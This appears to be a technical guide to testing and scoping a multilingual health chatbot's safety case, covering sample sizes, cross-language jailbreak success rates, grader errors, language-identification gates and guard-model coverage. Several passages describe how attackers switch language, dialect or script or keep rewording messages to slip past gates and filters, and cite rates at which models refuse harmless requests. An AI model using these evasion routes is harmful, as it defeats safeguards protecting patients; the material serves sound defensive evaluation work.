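|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Included Swahili in the training data | The model can probably read some Swahili |
| Tuned for | Trained the model further on good answers in Swahili | The provider expects people to use it in Swahili |
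| Tested for quality | Scored Swahili answers for accuracy or fluency | The answers are good on the kinds of question tested |
| Tested for safety | Sent dangerous requests in Swahili and judged the replies | The model handles the kinds of danger tested |

One of these meanings does not imply another. A provider may tune a model in Swahili without testing it on dangerous requests in that language, and an outside group may run safety tests in a language the provider never tuned for. For a health chatbot, accuracy is also part of safety, since a fluent answer with the wrong dose can kill. The deployer therefore needs tests of both dangerous requests and medical accuracy, and a general score for Swahili grammar or trivia would not be enough.

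When software makers speak of language coverage, they don't include safety, and the standard can be very low. In the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 48 Release Note*, Bhojpuri has "Basic" coverage, which is enough for a phone to offer it in the language menu.

A safety claim that calls a language supported should also name the component that supports it, because guard models and speech software have language limits too. Vendors of safety filters publish their own language lists, and Amazon's has two levels of support.

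### The chatbot's scope statement

The statement below uses these distinctions. The details are invented, and a real deployer would take them from its own tests. It opens with four rules:

- "Covered" means tested for safety and medical accuracy in the finished product.
- The statement applies only to the versions of the model, guard and speech software named in the safety case.
- Tags follow BCP 47 as registered on 1 December 2026, and swh excludes Congo Swahili.
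- Anything that no line covers is out of scope.

| Line | Covered | Excluded | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Typed English | en-IN, en-KE, en-TZ | Other regional varieties; Nigerian Pidgin | Users write like the Indian, Kenyan and Tanzanian testers |
| 2. Typed Hindi, Devanagari | hi-Deva | Bhojpuri, Marathi and other languages in this script | The test messages contain the spelling errors that users make |
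| 3. Typed Hindi, Latin letters | hi-Latn, and everyday Urdu that reads the same | Other Indian languages in Latin letters | Users improvise spellings much as the testers did |
| 4. Typed Swahili | swh-KE, swh-TZ | Congo Swahili; Sheng, an urban slang of Nairobi | Kenyans and Tanzanians write similarly enough to share one test set |
| 5. Speech | Live speech in the languages and regions above | Uploaded recordings | Transcripts preserve drug names, doses and words such as "not" |
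| 6. Mixing | English with Hindi in any proportion; Swahili with up to 30% English | Hindi with Swahili; three languages at once; mixtures with an undeclared language | Test messages switch languages where users do |
| 7. Encoding | Unicode text, normalised before any check | Base64 and other codes; look-alike letters; damaged text | The gate, guard and model all receive the same normalised text |
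| 8. Channel | Typed or pasted text; live microphone | Images, video, files and any text inside them; web links | No app or integration offers another way in |

Lines 3 and 6 show how awkward honest boundaries can be. Line 3 includes some Urdu because everyday Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same when spoken or written in Latin letters, so a promise to exclude Urdu would be impossible to keep. Line 6 leaves out messages that are half English and half Swahili, although pure English and Swahili with a little English are both covered. The deployer could close this gap with more tests, but until then many bilingual Kenyans will cross the boundary without noticing.

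### Where the statement attaches

In Goal Structuring Notation, the author attaches the statement as a context element to the top claim, which is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for the public in India and East Africa. The context then also applies to the claims below that one. If the author attached it only to the test results, the claims above them would still appear to cover every language.

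The top claim then splits into one claim for inputs inside the scope and another for inputs outside it, as Habli and colleagues propose. Both use the same scope statement, so every input falls under one of them. Under the first claim, lines 1 to 6 each get their own claim, test results and assumption. The second claim needs evidence about the gate and the fallback.

The assumptions in lines 7 and 8 concern the product itself, and the deployer can check them, so they should become claims with evidence. An engineer can trace whether the guard receives the same text as the model, and a tester can try to send a photograph through every app that connects to the chatbot. The assumptions about users are harder to settle before launch, but the deployer can test them later against message logs. If the logs show that people spell romanised Hindi quite differently from the testers, the claim for line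 3 loses its support, but the claim for typed Swahili still stands. The deployer then has to run new tests or issue a version of the statement without line 3.

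## How much testing does each declared language and channel need?

Each line of the health chatbot's scope statement must be supported by test results. The number of tests depends on how finely the deployer divides the scope and how low a failure rate it wants to claim. To claim a failure rate below 1% separately for every language, channel and type of harm, the deployer needs at least 21,000 tests.

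### The table of cells

The deployer can lay out the scope as a table, with a row for each form of input and a column for each type of harm. The chatbot has seven forms of input, four typed and three spoken. If the deployer lists ten types of harm, such as lethal doses, wrong dosage advice and missed emergencies, the table has 70 cells, and mixed-language messages would add more.

Test results for one combination of language and channel can't be reliably inferred from results for others. Such inference assumes that language and channel each have a fixed effect, and measurements contradict that. For example, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in typed Hindi and in spoken English may not refuse them in spoken Hindi.

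Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, put 363 harmful scenarios to four models in US English and Mexican Spanish, both as text alone and with an image. Native speakers rated the answers, and an attack counted as a success if the rater found the answer even mildly harmful. These were the success rates against the two weakest models:

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
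|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

In English, adding an image lowered Pixtral's rate by 9.9 percentage points. The same drop in Spanish would have brought its rate down to 23.4%, but the measured rate was 30.7%. The models also ranked differently, with Pixtral weakest in English and Qwen weakest in Spanish. Different people rated each language. A more lenient Spanish-speaking panel could explain lower rates overall, but it is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. Role-play attacks were less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks that relied on explicit images were more effective.

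The effect of speech on safety also varies. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models with recordings of real people in five languages. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, and did worse when the harmful content was spoken. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), however, found that refusals carried over from text to audio with little loss, although models leaked far more private information in response to audio. A deployer therefore cannot test only in text and apply a standard adjustment for speech.

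If the chatbot could look things up online, its deployer would have to test that step separately from the answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that ten models agreed to fetch a web page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in other languages.

### How many clean tests a cell needs

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate in one cell is p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

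(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a cell passes all 300 tests, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Testing 70 cells this way takes 21,000 tests. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a team tested many cells whose true failure rate was just above 1%, about one in 20 would still pass all 300 tests.

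The next table applies the formula to imaginary results for one type of harm, lethal doses.

| Form of input | Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Typed Hindi, Devanagari | 300 | 1% |
| Typed Hindi, Latin letters | 60 | 5% |
| Typed Swahili | 300 | 1% |
| Spoken English | 300 | 1% |
| Spoken Hindi | 0 | None |
| Spoken Swahili | 0 | None |

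This chatbot has never failed a test, yet its deployer can support a 1% claim in only four of the seven rows.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts. In five other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%), including 8 out of 75 in Swahili. A team that tested only in English could have reported a perfect score, although zero failures in 75 prompts still allows a failure rate of up to 4% in English.

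### Making all 70 bounds hold at once

A 5% chance of error in each cell adds up. If all 70 cells had a true failure rate just above 1%, three or four of them would probably still pass 300 tests. The chatbot's top claim covers the whole scope, so its deployer needs confidence in all 70 bounds together. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% equally among the cells:

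n = ln(0.05 / 70) / ln(0.99) ≈ 720

At 720 clean tests per cell, the total is about 50,000. The correction works even if the cells share weaknesses, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of each bound's chance of being wrong. Shared weaknesses are likely when one model answers in all the cells. The number of tests needed per cell grows slowly as cells are added, and would be about 790 with 140 cells.

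Even a good system is unlikely to pass this many tests without a failure. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests in one cell and practically no chance of doing so in all 70. The deployer should therefore plan for some failures. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so supporting a 1% claim for a single cell takes about 470 tests with one failure or 630 with two. The team has to fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping when the results look good understates the failure rate. The team also needs fresh prompts after repairing a failure.

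The tests must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten tests than to 300. Translation can inflate the total in a similar way. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a guard model, uses a benchmark of 29,053 responses, made up of 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

Recording speech may be the hardest part. Thirty spoken cells with 300 requests each require 9,000 recordings, or 15 hours at the six-second average in RedVox. The 52 researchers who took part in that project produced about two and a quarter hours of speech, and only half of them agreed to release it publicly.

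A deployer can run fewer tests by setting looser limits for less serious harms. With a 1% limit for the three most serious types and 5% for the other seven, the chatbot needs 300 clean tests in each of 21 cells and 60 in each of the other 49. That makes 9,240 tests, before any correction to make all the bounds hold at once. The safety case should state both limits so that nobody applies the 1% claim to every harm.

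### When to use the average and when the worst cell

Suppose 95% of the chatbot's traffic fails 0.5% of the time, and the remaining 5%, all in Swahili, fails 20% of the time. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

An overall failure rate of about 1.5% is within a product's 2% limit, even though one Swahili request in five fails and Swahili accounts for about two thirds of all failures. Sampling in proportion to traffic can hide the problem further. Only 15 of 300 tests would be in Swahili, and even if all 15 passed, the Swahili failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

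The traffic-weighted average failure rate is the right measure of total harm from accidents, because it predicts how many people will get a dangerous answer. It can also show whether a new version of the chatbot would hurt fewer people than the old one. But a deployer could improve the average by perfecting English and neglecting Swahili, so the safety case also needs a maximum failure rate for each language.

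For deliberate misuse, the worst cell matters most because attackers can choose Swahili. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times in Swahili has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. Using the 1.5% average instead would give 7%. Even the worst cell's figure covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, and a determined attacker will look for others. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that native speakers run these tests and combine tricks, such as switching dialect and script in the same request.

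### What counts as a clean test

A model may give a harmless answer because it misunderstood the request, not because its safeguards worked. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), the open model PALO gave unsafe answers to up to 35% of harmful requests shown as English text in an image. For Bengali, Hindi and Urdu text, the rate was 4% or less, because the model couldn't read those scripts and often described imaginary scenes instead. A later version that could read those scripts might answer the same requests.

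Savoldi and colleagues put such answers in a separate category, "safe by accident". These made up 9.9% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight models overall. The chatbot's deployer should leave them out of n. For example, 300 tests with 30 misunderstandings count as 270 and give a bound of 1.1%. In a health product, these answers are also a hazard, because a parent whose question about an overdose was misheard gets no help.

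A chatbot that refused everything would also give no harmful answers in testing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with closely matched harmless ones and counts how often a model refuses the harmless ones. It also reports that replacing a detail with a local one made attacks less successful against most leading models but more successful against two others. Translated prompts can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

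### Checking the grader

With tens of thousands of answers, a deployer will probably use another model to grade them. If that grader misses a share m of the failures, a clean run supports only a weaker bound:

p ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − m))

The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English. If the deployer used it as a grader, 300 Hindi tests with no detected failures would put an upper bound of about 1.3% on the failure rate, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 390 tests. More tests help only if the misses are random. If the grader never detects a wrong dose written in Devanagari numerals, running more tests won't reveal that error.

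A grader can also perform equally well in two languages on one set of material but not on another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*, had five models judge whether prompts and responses were safe, across 18 languages in total. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of warnings that are correct. GPT-5.2 scored 0.76 in both English and Hindi on a standard set of responses, but 0.76 in English and 0.55 in Hindi on responses based on regional AI rules. The report's "multilingual safety" ranking is based on this judging task, so it does not measure how the models answer harmful requests in those languages.

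The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate automated graders separately for each language and cultural context. It cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Culture matters because the same answer can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, for example where a hazardous material is easier to buy.

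The 3/n formula also gives the size of a validation sample. If native speakers write 300 clearly dangerous Swahili answers and the grader catches them all, its miss rate for such answers is below about 1%. With 30 answers, the bound would be 10%.

### The Forum's tiers and reporting advice

The Forum suggests three tiers for deciding how thoroughly to test each language. High-priority languages get "full capability", and developers choose them by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources. A second group gets "basic capability", and low-resource languages get a minimum safety floor and targeted research. The Forum wants broader coverage for adversarial testing, since attackers can use any language, even one with few ordinary users.

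The Forum wrote this advice for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and it sets no sample sizes, so a deployer who adopts the tiers still has to choose the sample sizes. The chatbot's scope statement declares Swahili safe, so Swahili needs the same evidence as English, even though it could fall into the lowest tier as a low-resource language. Languages outside the scope need fewer tests, which check that the fallback works.

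The Forum also asks developers to report how often raters disagreed and to break down results by language, type of harm, method of attack and, where relevant, dialect or script. A single score would hide a failure confined to one script or one type of harm.

### Results from a large developer

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports safety results by language, which developers rarely do. Anthropic tested the model with harmful and harmless requests on 15 sensitive topics in seven languages. The table shows how often the model failed to respond safely to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones.

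| Error | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response to a harmful request | 0.89% | 0.13% | 0.36% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0.37% | 1.09% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.82% | 0.35% | 1.06% |

The model gave unsafe responses most often in English, about four times as often as in Hindi. But it refused harmless requests nearly three times as often in Hindi as in English. Anthropic gives no error bars for individual languages. Its margin of error for all seven combined is ±0.05 percentage points, so the margin for one language would be roughly two or three times as wide. The gap between English and Hindi is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between French and Russian may be due to chance.

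These results don't provide the evidence needed for the chatbot's cells. Anthropic's main set had 6,000 handwritten prompts. If Anthropic ran all of them in every language and split them evenly by topic and type, each topic had 200 harmful requests per language, enough to bound the failure rate at 1.5% at best. A harder set had 5,000 harmful requests per topic, but only in English. Swahili was not among the languages, and the card gives one figure for Hindi without separating the two scripts.

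Later cards may not repeat the breakdown. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in the same seven languages but combines the languages in its results for single requests. Fable 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product gives the model) and to 99.53% with the prompt from Anthropic's own chat product. The score without the prompt was lower partly because of questions about illegal drugs, where the model would decline to name a dose but then explain how to inject more safely. A health chatbot could easily do the same, so its deployer has to test the finished product with its own prompt. It is also hard to judge any one language from the combined figure, since six languages at 97% and one at 81% would average almost the same as all seven at 94.67%.

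## Can software reliably tell which language an input is in?

Software can identify the language of a clean, complete paragraph very reliably. It does much worse on the short, misspelt or mixed-language messages that people send to chatbots. The health chatbot's deployer would rely on this software, known as language identification (LID), for its language gate. The gate can fail by admitting a message in Tamil or by flagging one in Swahili.

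### How language identification works

Most LID tools for text rely on short runs of letters, called character n-grams. The Swahili word "dawa" (medicine), for example, contains the three-letter runs "daw" and "awa". Some runs are more common in certain languages, such as "the" and "ing" in English and "kwa" in Swahili. *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (van der Goot, 2025) describes one early method that lists the 400 most frequent runs of one to five letters in each language, makes the same list for a new text, and picks the language with the most similar list.

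Many current tools use a design called fastText. It turns each word and each run of letters into a list of numbers, then combines these lists into one. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers in the combined list by weights learned in training and adds up the results to give each language a score. Larger neural networks can detect more complex patterns but need more computing power.

A function called softmax then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. If a tool has only three labels and s stands for a score, the percentage for English is:

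p(English) = e^s(English) / (e^s(English) + e^s(Hindi) + e^s(Swahili))

Suppose an English message scores 2 for English, 0 for Hindi and −1 for Swahili. Softmax gives 84% for English, 11% for Hindi and 4% for Swahili. Suppose a Tamil message in Latin letters fits all three languages badly and scores −8, −10 and −11. Softmax gives the same percentages, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A gate that admits any message with at least 50% for a declared language would admit the Tamil message as English.

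A gate needs labels for the languages it is meant to exclude. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool whose list of languages a deployer can shorten without retraining. This saves time when every input is certain to be in a listed language. But in a gate, a tool limited to English, Hindi and Swahili would label every Tamil message as one of those three.

### Accuracy on web text

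Researchers start with two measures for each language. Precision (P) is the share of texts labelled Swahili that really are Swahili, and recall (R) is the share of Swahili texts that the tool labels correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A tool with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all languages, so Kikuyu counts as much as English. The false positive rate for Swahili is the share of texts in other languages that the tool labels Swahili.

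CommonLID, the test set by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, contains 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties. They ran eight tools on it and on five other sets, including FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. The table shows macro-averaged F1 scores out of 100. In the last column, a tool scores zero for each language it does not cover.

| Tool | FLORES+, covered languages | CommonLID, covered languages | CommonLID languages covered | CommonLID, all languages |
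|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

Every tool did worse on web text than on clean sentences, and GlotLID's score fell by 28 points. CLD2, an older tool from Google, has the best score when each tool is scored only on the languages it covers, but it covers 28 fewer languages than GlotLID. On all six test sets combined, limited to 76 languages that seven of the tools share, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7.

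The language of a line in CommonLID is probably easier to identify than that of a chat message. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines with fewer than 10 characters, and the remaining lines average about 215. The romanised Hindi question about a headache and paracetamol, quoted earlier, has 47. LID tools also pre-sorted the text for the volunteers, so text that those tools cannot recognise was unlikely to be included. On the other hand, some of the tools' apparent errors reflect disputed boundaries between languages.

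F1 also doesn't translate directly into a gate's error rate. If a tool labels an English message as Swahili, its F1 falls, but the gate still correctly admits the message. If it labels a Kikuyu message as Swahili, the gate admits a message it should have stopped. The deployer therefore has to measure the errors of the finished gate.

A deployer might instead ask a large language model to name the language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 15,000 samples from the six test sets. GPT-5 scored 91.8 on the 76 shared languages, against GlotLID's 93.5, but only 66.6 on a comparison set of African languages, against GlotLID's 90.6. The samples included Bible translations, which also make up much of GlotLID's training data for rarer languages, so GlotLID's lead may be smaller on chat messages. Newer language models may also do better. But GPT-5 was weakest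 on African languages, and a gate for East Africa has to recognise many of them in order to exclude them.

### Short and informal messages

LID tools are less accurate on very short texts. Van der Goot trained five types of model and found that they were generally about as accurate with 100 characters as with 1,000, but much less accurate with 10. In *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026), a simple classifier for six languages that all use Latin letters was right 84.0% of the time on texts under 50 characters, 95.6% on texts of 50 to 150, and 100% on longer ones. Many chat replies are a single word, such as "ndiyo" or "haan" ("yes" in Swahili and Hindi).

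Informal writing causes further errors. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) compared eight tools on several kinds of text. GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3 on translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets. ConLID, designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better, fell from 94.1 to 59.2. LangID, an older tool that covers only 97 languages, scored highest on tweets, at 77.4. Van der Goot likewise concludes that larger models do better on text like their training data, while the smaller models in that study held up better on other kinds.

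The language of text that is both short and informal can be very hard to identify. Meister and colleagues trained two tools on Wikipedia and tested them on short sentences that volunteers contributed in 201 languages. The fastText tool scored a macro-averaged F1 of 16, and their own tool scored 42. Both would do better with more varied training data, but a deployer should not assume that a tool's score on encyclopedia text applies to its own users' messages.

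### Mixed and closely related languages

Standard language identification tools give each text one label, so they handle mixed languages badly. Ojo and colleagues took each tool's two highest-scoring labels and checked whether they matched the two languages in a sentence. The best tool got both right in 0.44% of sentences mixing English with Hindi and 0.18% of those mixing English with Tamil. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. The tools identified one of the two languages about half the time, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English.

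If the chatbot's gate misses the Tamil in a mixture of Tamil and English, it admits an undeclared language. A user could cause this by accident by using English words for symptoms and drugs in a Tamil message. Missing the Hindi in a mixture of Hindi and English does no harm, because both languages are in scope.

Closely related languages are hard to separate even in unmixed text. Fedorova and colleagues tested their tool, OpenLID-v3, on speeches from the parliaments of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia. It correctly labelled only 54% of the Serbian sentences, and only 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian. About a fifth of the errors they checked by hand involved sentences with no feature that clearly belonged to one of the languages, so a native speaker might not be able to label them either.

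If a tool has no label for a language, it may label text in that language as a related one. The previous version of OpenLID labelled 31% of a set of supposedly Occitan text as Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Fedorova and colleagues found that four of the seven documents in the set were in Francoprovençal, which the tool did not cover. A tool without a label for Bhojpuri could similarly label it Hindi, and the gate would admit it.

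### Hindi in Latin letters

Many Indian languages are easy to tell apart by their script, but romanisation removes this clue. According to *The Invisible Gap* (2026), hundreds of millions of people use Latin letters for digital services in Indian languages. Romanised text has no standard spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word meaning "complete", which writers of both Hindi and Urdu spell "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn".

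On an earlier benchmark of Indian languages, the best tools identified almost 99% of texts in their native scripts but only about 80% of romanised ones. Benton and colleagues raised the figure for romanised texts to 92.2% by training a simple classifier on many different spellings of the same words. In tests on 11 of the languages, an intermediate version of their method raised the F1 score for Hindi from 65.5 to 83.4, and for Urdu from 56.3 to 74.3. It recognised 85.7% of romanised Hindi sentences, so a gate that required the label "Hindi" would wrongly stop about one in seven. The chatbot's scope already includes everyday Urdu in Latin letters, so its gate could accept either label to avoid some of these errors.

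Artificial test data can make language identification look more accurate than it is. An earlier tool identified the language of 96.0% of sentences romanised by software, but only 80.4% of those romanised by people. The software spelled each word the same way every time, as it had in the training data. The deployer should therefore test the gate on messages that people typed. Even the human-written sentences in this benchmark came from Wikipedia, and the 20 languages did not include English, which the chatbot's gate must also recognise.

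### Speech

For speech, language identification (LID) usually comes first, because its result determines which speech-recognition software transcribes the recording. If a call in Maithili is labeled as Hindi, the Hindi software will produce a poor transcript, and every later check will rely on it.

*Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026) describes a tool built from 54,643 hours of recordings to identify 22 Indian languages and Indian English. Its F1 averaged 91.4 across 37 test conditions with ten languages, about five points above Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one-second clips, it scored about 76, Gemini 52 and OpenAI's GPT-audio 14. In a test of all 23 languages, its F1 was 84.3 for Hindi and 97.4 for Tamil. It has no label for Swahili, so the chatbot's deployer would need to add another tool or train this one further.

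Speech that mixes languages is harder still to identify. Fernandes and Choudhary cite a finding that more than half of the inserted segments in mixed speech last only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (2026) compares methods for identifying every language in a recording. All of them struggled with language combinations absent from training, with speech that was mostly English, and with recordings containing three languages.

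Accent can also mislead a tool, as *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) argues. If English is declared and Tamil is not, a gate that labels a Tamil speaker's English as Tamil will block a message it should accept. The deployer should therefore also test the gate on English spoken by speakers of undeclared languages.

### What error rates mean in practice

Even a gate with apparently low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of a million messages are out of scope, and that the gate catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

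- Out-of-scope messages caught: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- Out-of-scope messages missed: 1,000
- In-scope messages wrongly flagged: 0.02 × 990,000 = 19,800

The gate flags 28,800 messages, of which 9,000 (31%) are truly out of scope. The next table keeps the same error rates and varies the share of out-of-scope messages.

| Out of scope | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Missed |
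|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% | 100 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% | 10,000 |

Caswell, Bapna and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in *Language ID in the Wild*. They trained language-identification models on up to 1,629 languages, with scores comparable to published averages above 90% F1. They then used the models to collect web text. For many of the rarer languages, people judged only about 5% of the collected text to be in the right language. These languages are so scarce online that a tiny share of mislabelled English pages can outnumber the real ones. Precision and F1 therefore depend on the mix of languages in the test, whereas the catch rate and the rate of wrong flags do not depend on how common out-of-scope messages are.

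An overall error rate also doesn't show whose messages are wrongly flagged. Suppose romanised Hindi makes up 20% of in-scope messages, and the gate wrongly flags 8% of it but only 0.5% of everything else. The overall rate is 2%, but people who type Hindi in Latin letters receive four fifths of the wrong flags. The deployer needs a separate error rate for each line of the scope statement.

Statistics about admitted messages can mislead in the other direction, by making the gate look more effective than it is. In the 1% example, 99.9% of the 971,200 messages the gate admits are in scope, but 99% would have been in scope without any gate. The 1,000 out-of-scope messages the gate missed may include questions about overdoses.

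### Ways to build a gate

The simplest part of a gate is a rule that detects undeclared scripts, such as Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, by their Unicode code points. The rule wrongly flags almost no input in declared languages, provided it allows for a stray foreign word or name. It cannot detect Tamil written in Latin letters, or distinguish Marathi from Hindi, since both use Devanagari.

Developers can train a tool with an "other" class for text that belongs to none of its languages. OpenLID-v3 has a "not-a-language" label for material such as program code and damaged text. Fedorova and colleagues found that it sometimes gave this label to real sentences, particularly run-on, colloquial ones with little punctuation. A gate that rejects text with this label would turn away some people who write informally. An "other" class may also fail on languages absent from its training data, so the deployer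 should test those separately. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (2026) describes a 2026 competition that tests speech tools this way, with one task for 35 known languages and another for 40 unseen ones.

**Abstention.** The gate can decline to choose a language when the top percentage is low or the two best scores are close. In the tests by Fedorova and colleagues, a 50% threshold made only a small difference. A low percentage is a useful warning only if the percentages are well calibrated, meaning the tool is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90%. The gate can also require a minimum length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for the related task of detecting AI-written text, where the detector returns "not enough text" if the input is too short. In a health chatbot, a minimum length would disadvantage people who send very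 short messages, and someone in an emergency may type only "help" or the name of a drug.

A gate can combine several tools' labels for the same message. Suppose two tools each catch 90% of out-of-scope messages and wrongly flag 2% of in-scope ones, and their errors are independent. If the gate flags a message when either tool does, it catches 99% but wrongly flags about 4%. If it flags a message only when both do, it wrongly flags 0.04% but catches only 81%. Real tools often share training data, so their errors overlap and combining them helps less.

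Requiring two tools to agree on the language can exclude whole groups. When Fedorova and colleagues accepted only labels on which OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed, precision on three regional languages of Italy rose slightly, to 98.5%, but the rule excluded 45% of the samples in one of them, Venetian. On a set of tweets in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two tools never agreed. Adding the tools' percentages avoids this loss, but may bring only a small gain. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) combined two tools in this way and reached an F1 of 90.6 on translations of a human rights text, compared with 89.2 and 90.1 for the tools alone.

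**Labelling by span.** A tool can label each word or phrase instead of the whole message, which gives it a chance of catching a Tamil phrase in an English message. But each span gives the tool less text to work with, and errors add up across a message. If a tool wrongly flags 2% of words and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one word in 18% of ten-word messages (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Personal names are a particular risk because they can appear in any language. The gate could require several flagged words before it acts, but it would then miss short Tamil phrases, and people who mix declared languages would still be wrongly flagged more often than others.

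**Conversation history.** Earlier messages can help with a short one. Suppose an ambiguous reply is twice as likely to occur in Tamil as in Hindi, but the conversation so far suggests a 95% chance that the user is writing Hindi and a 5% chance of Tamil. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(Hindi) = (0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) ≈ 90%

The gate would admit the reply as Hindi. This design still covers short replies, but it can't help with the first message and is slow to detect a real change of language. A parent might hand the phone to a grandparent who speaks only Tamil, or an attacker might begin in English and then switch.

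The deployer can combine these designs, for example by checking the script first, running a tool that covers many languages on the rest, and using the history only for short messages. How strict the gate should be depends partly on what happens to a flagged message. A wrong flag delays the user by a few seconds if the chatbot merely asks which language they prefer, but it could deprive someone of urgent help if the chatbot refuses to continue.

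### What a safety case may claim

If a gate is used alone, the safety case may claim the error rates the deployer measured for the languages and kinds of message it tested. For example, a supportable claim might be, "In tests with messages typed by Tamil speakers, the gate flagged 95% of romanised messages over 50 characters and 70% of shorter ones." The deployer would need similar figures for other undeclared languages, for mixtures and for speech, as well as the rate of wrong flags for each line of the scope statement. By the 3/n rule, if the gate catches all of 300 independent test messages in Tamil, its miss rate for similar messages is below about 1%.

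The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the chatbot gives ordinary answers only to inputs in English, Hindi or Swahili. A tested script rule can come close to ensuring this for messages entirely in Tamil script. But some romanised, mixed, very short or spoken messages will get through, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it does. The deployer also has no measurement of how often messages get through in languages it never tested. A safety case that relies on the gate must therefore treat these messages as expected inputs and show what the model and its other safeguards do with them.

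## Which languages do safety classifiers cover?

Some messages in undeclared languages will get past the health chatbot's language gate, and dangerous requests will also arrive in its declared languages, English, Hindi and Swahili. In both cases the deployer relies partly on guard models, which are classifiers that check inputs and outputs for harmful content. Developers say their guard models cover between eight and 119 languages, but they have published results for far fewer. Coverage can also differ between safeguards sold as one package. For example, English is the only one of the chatbot's three languages that all the safeguards in Amazon's package cover.

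### How a guard learns several languages

A safety classifier learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Most languages have few labelled examples, so developers translate existing ones. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million exchanges between users and chatbots in 17 languages. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety tests for Polish, that set relies heavily on machine translation.

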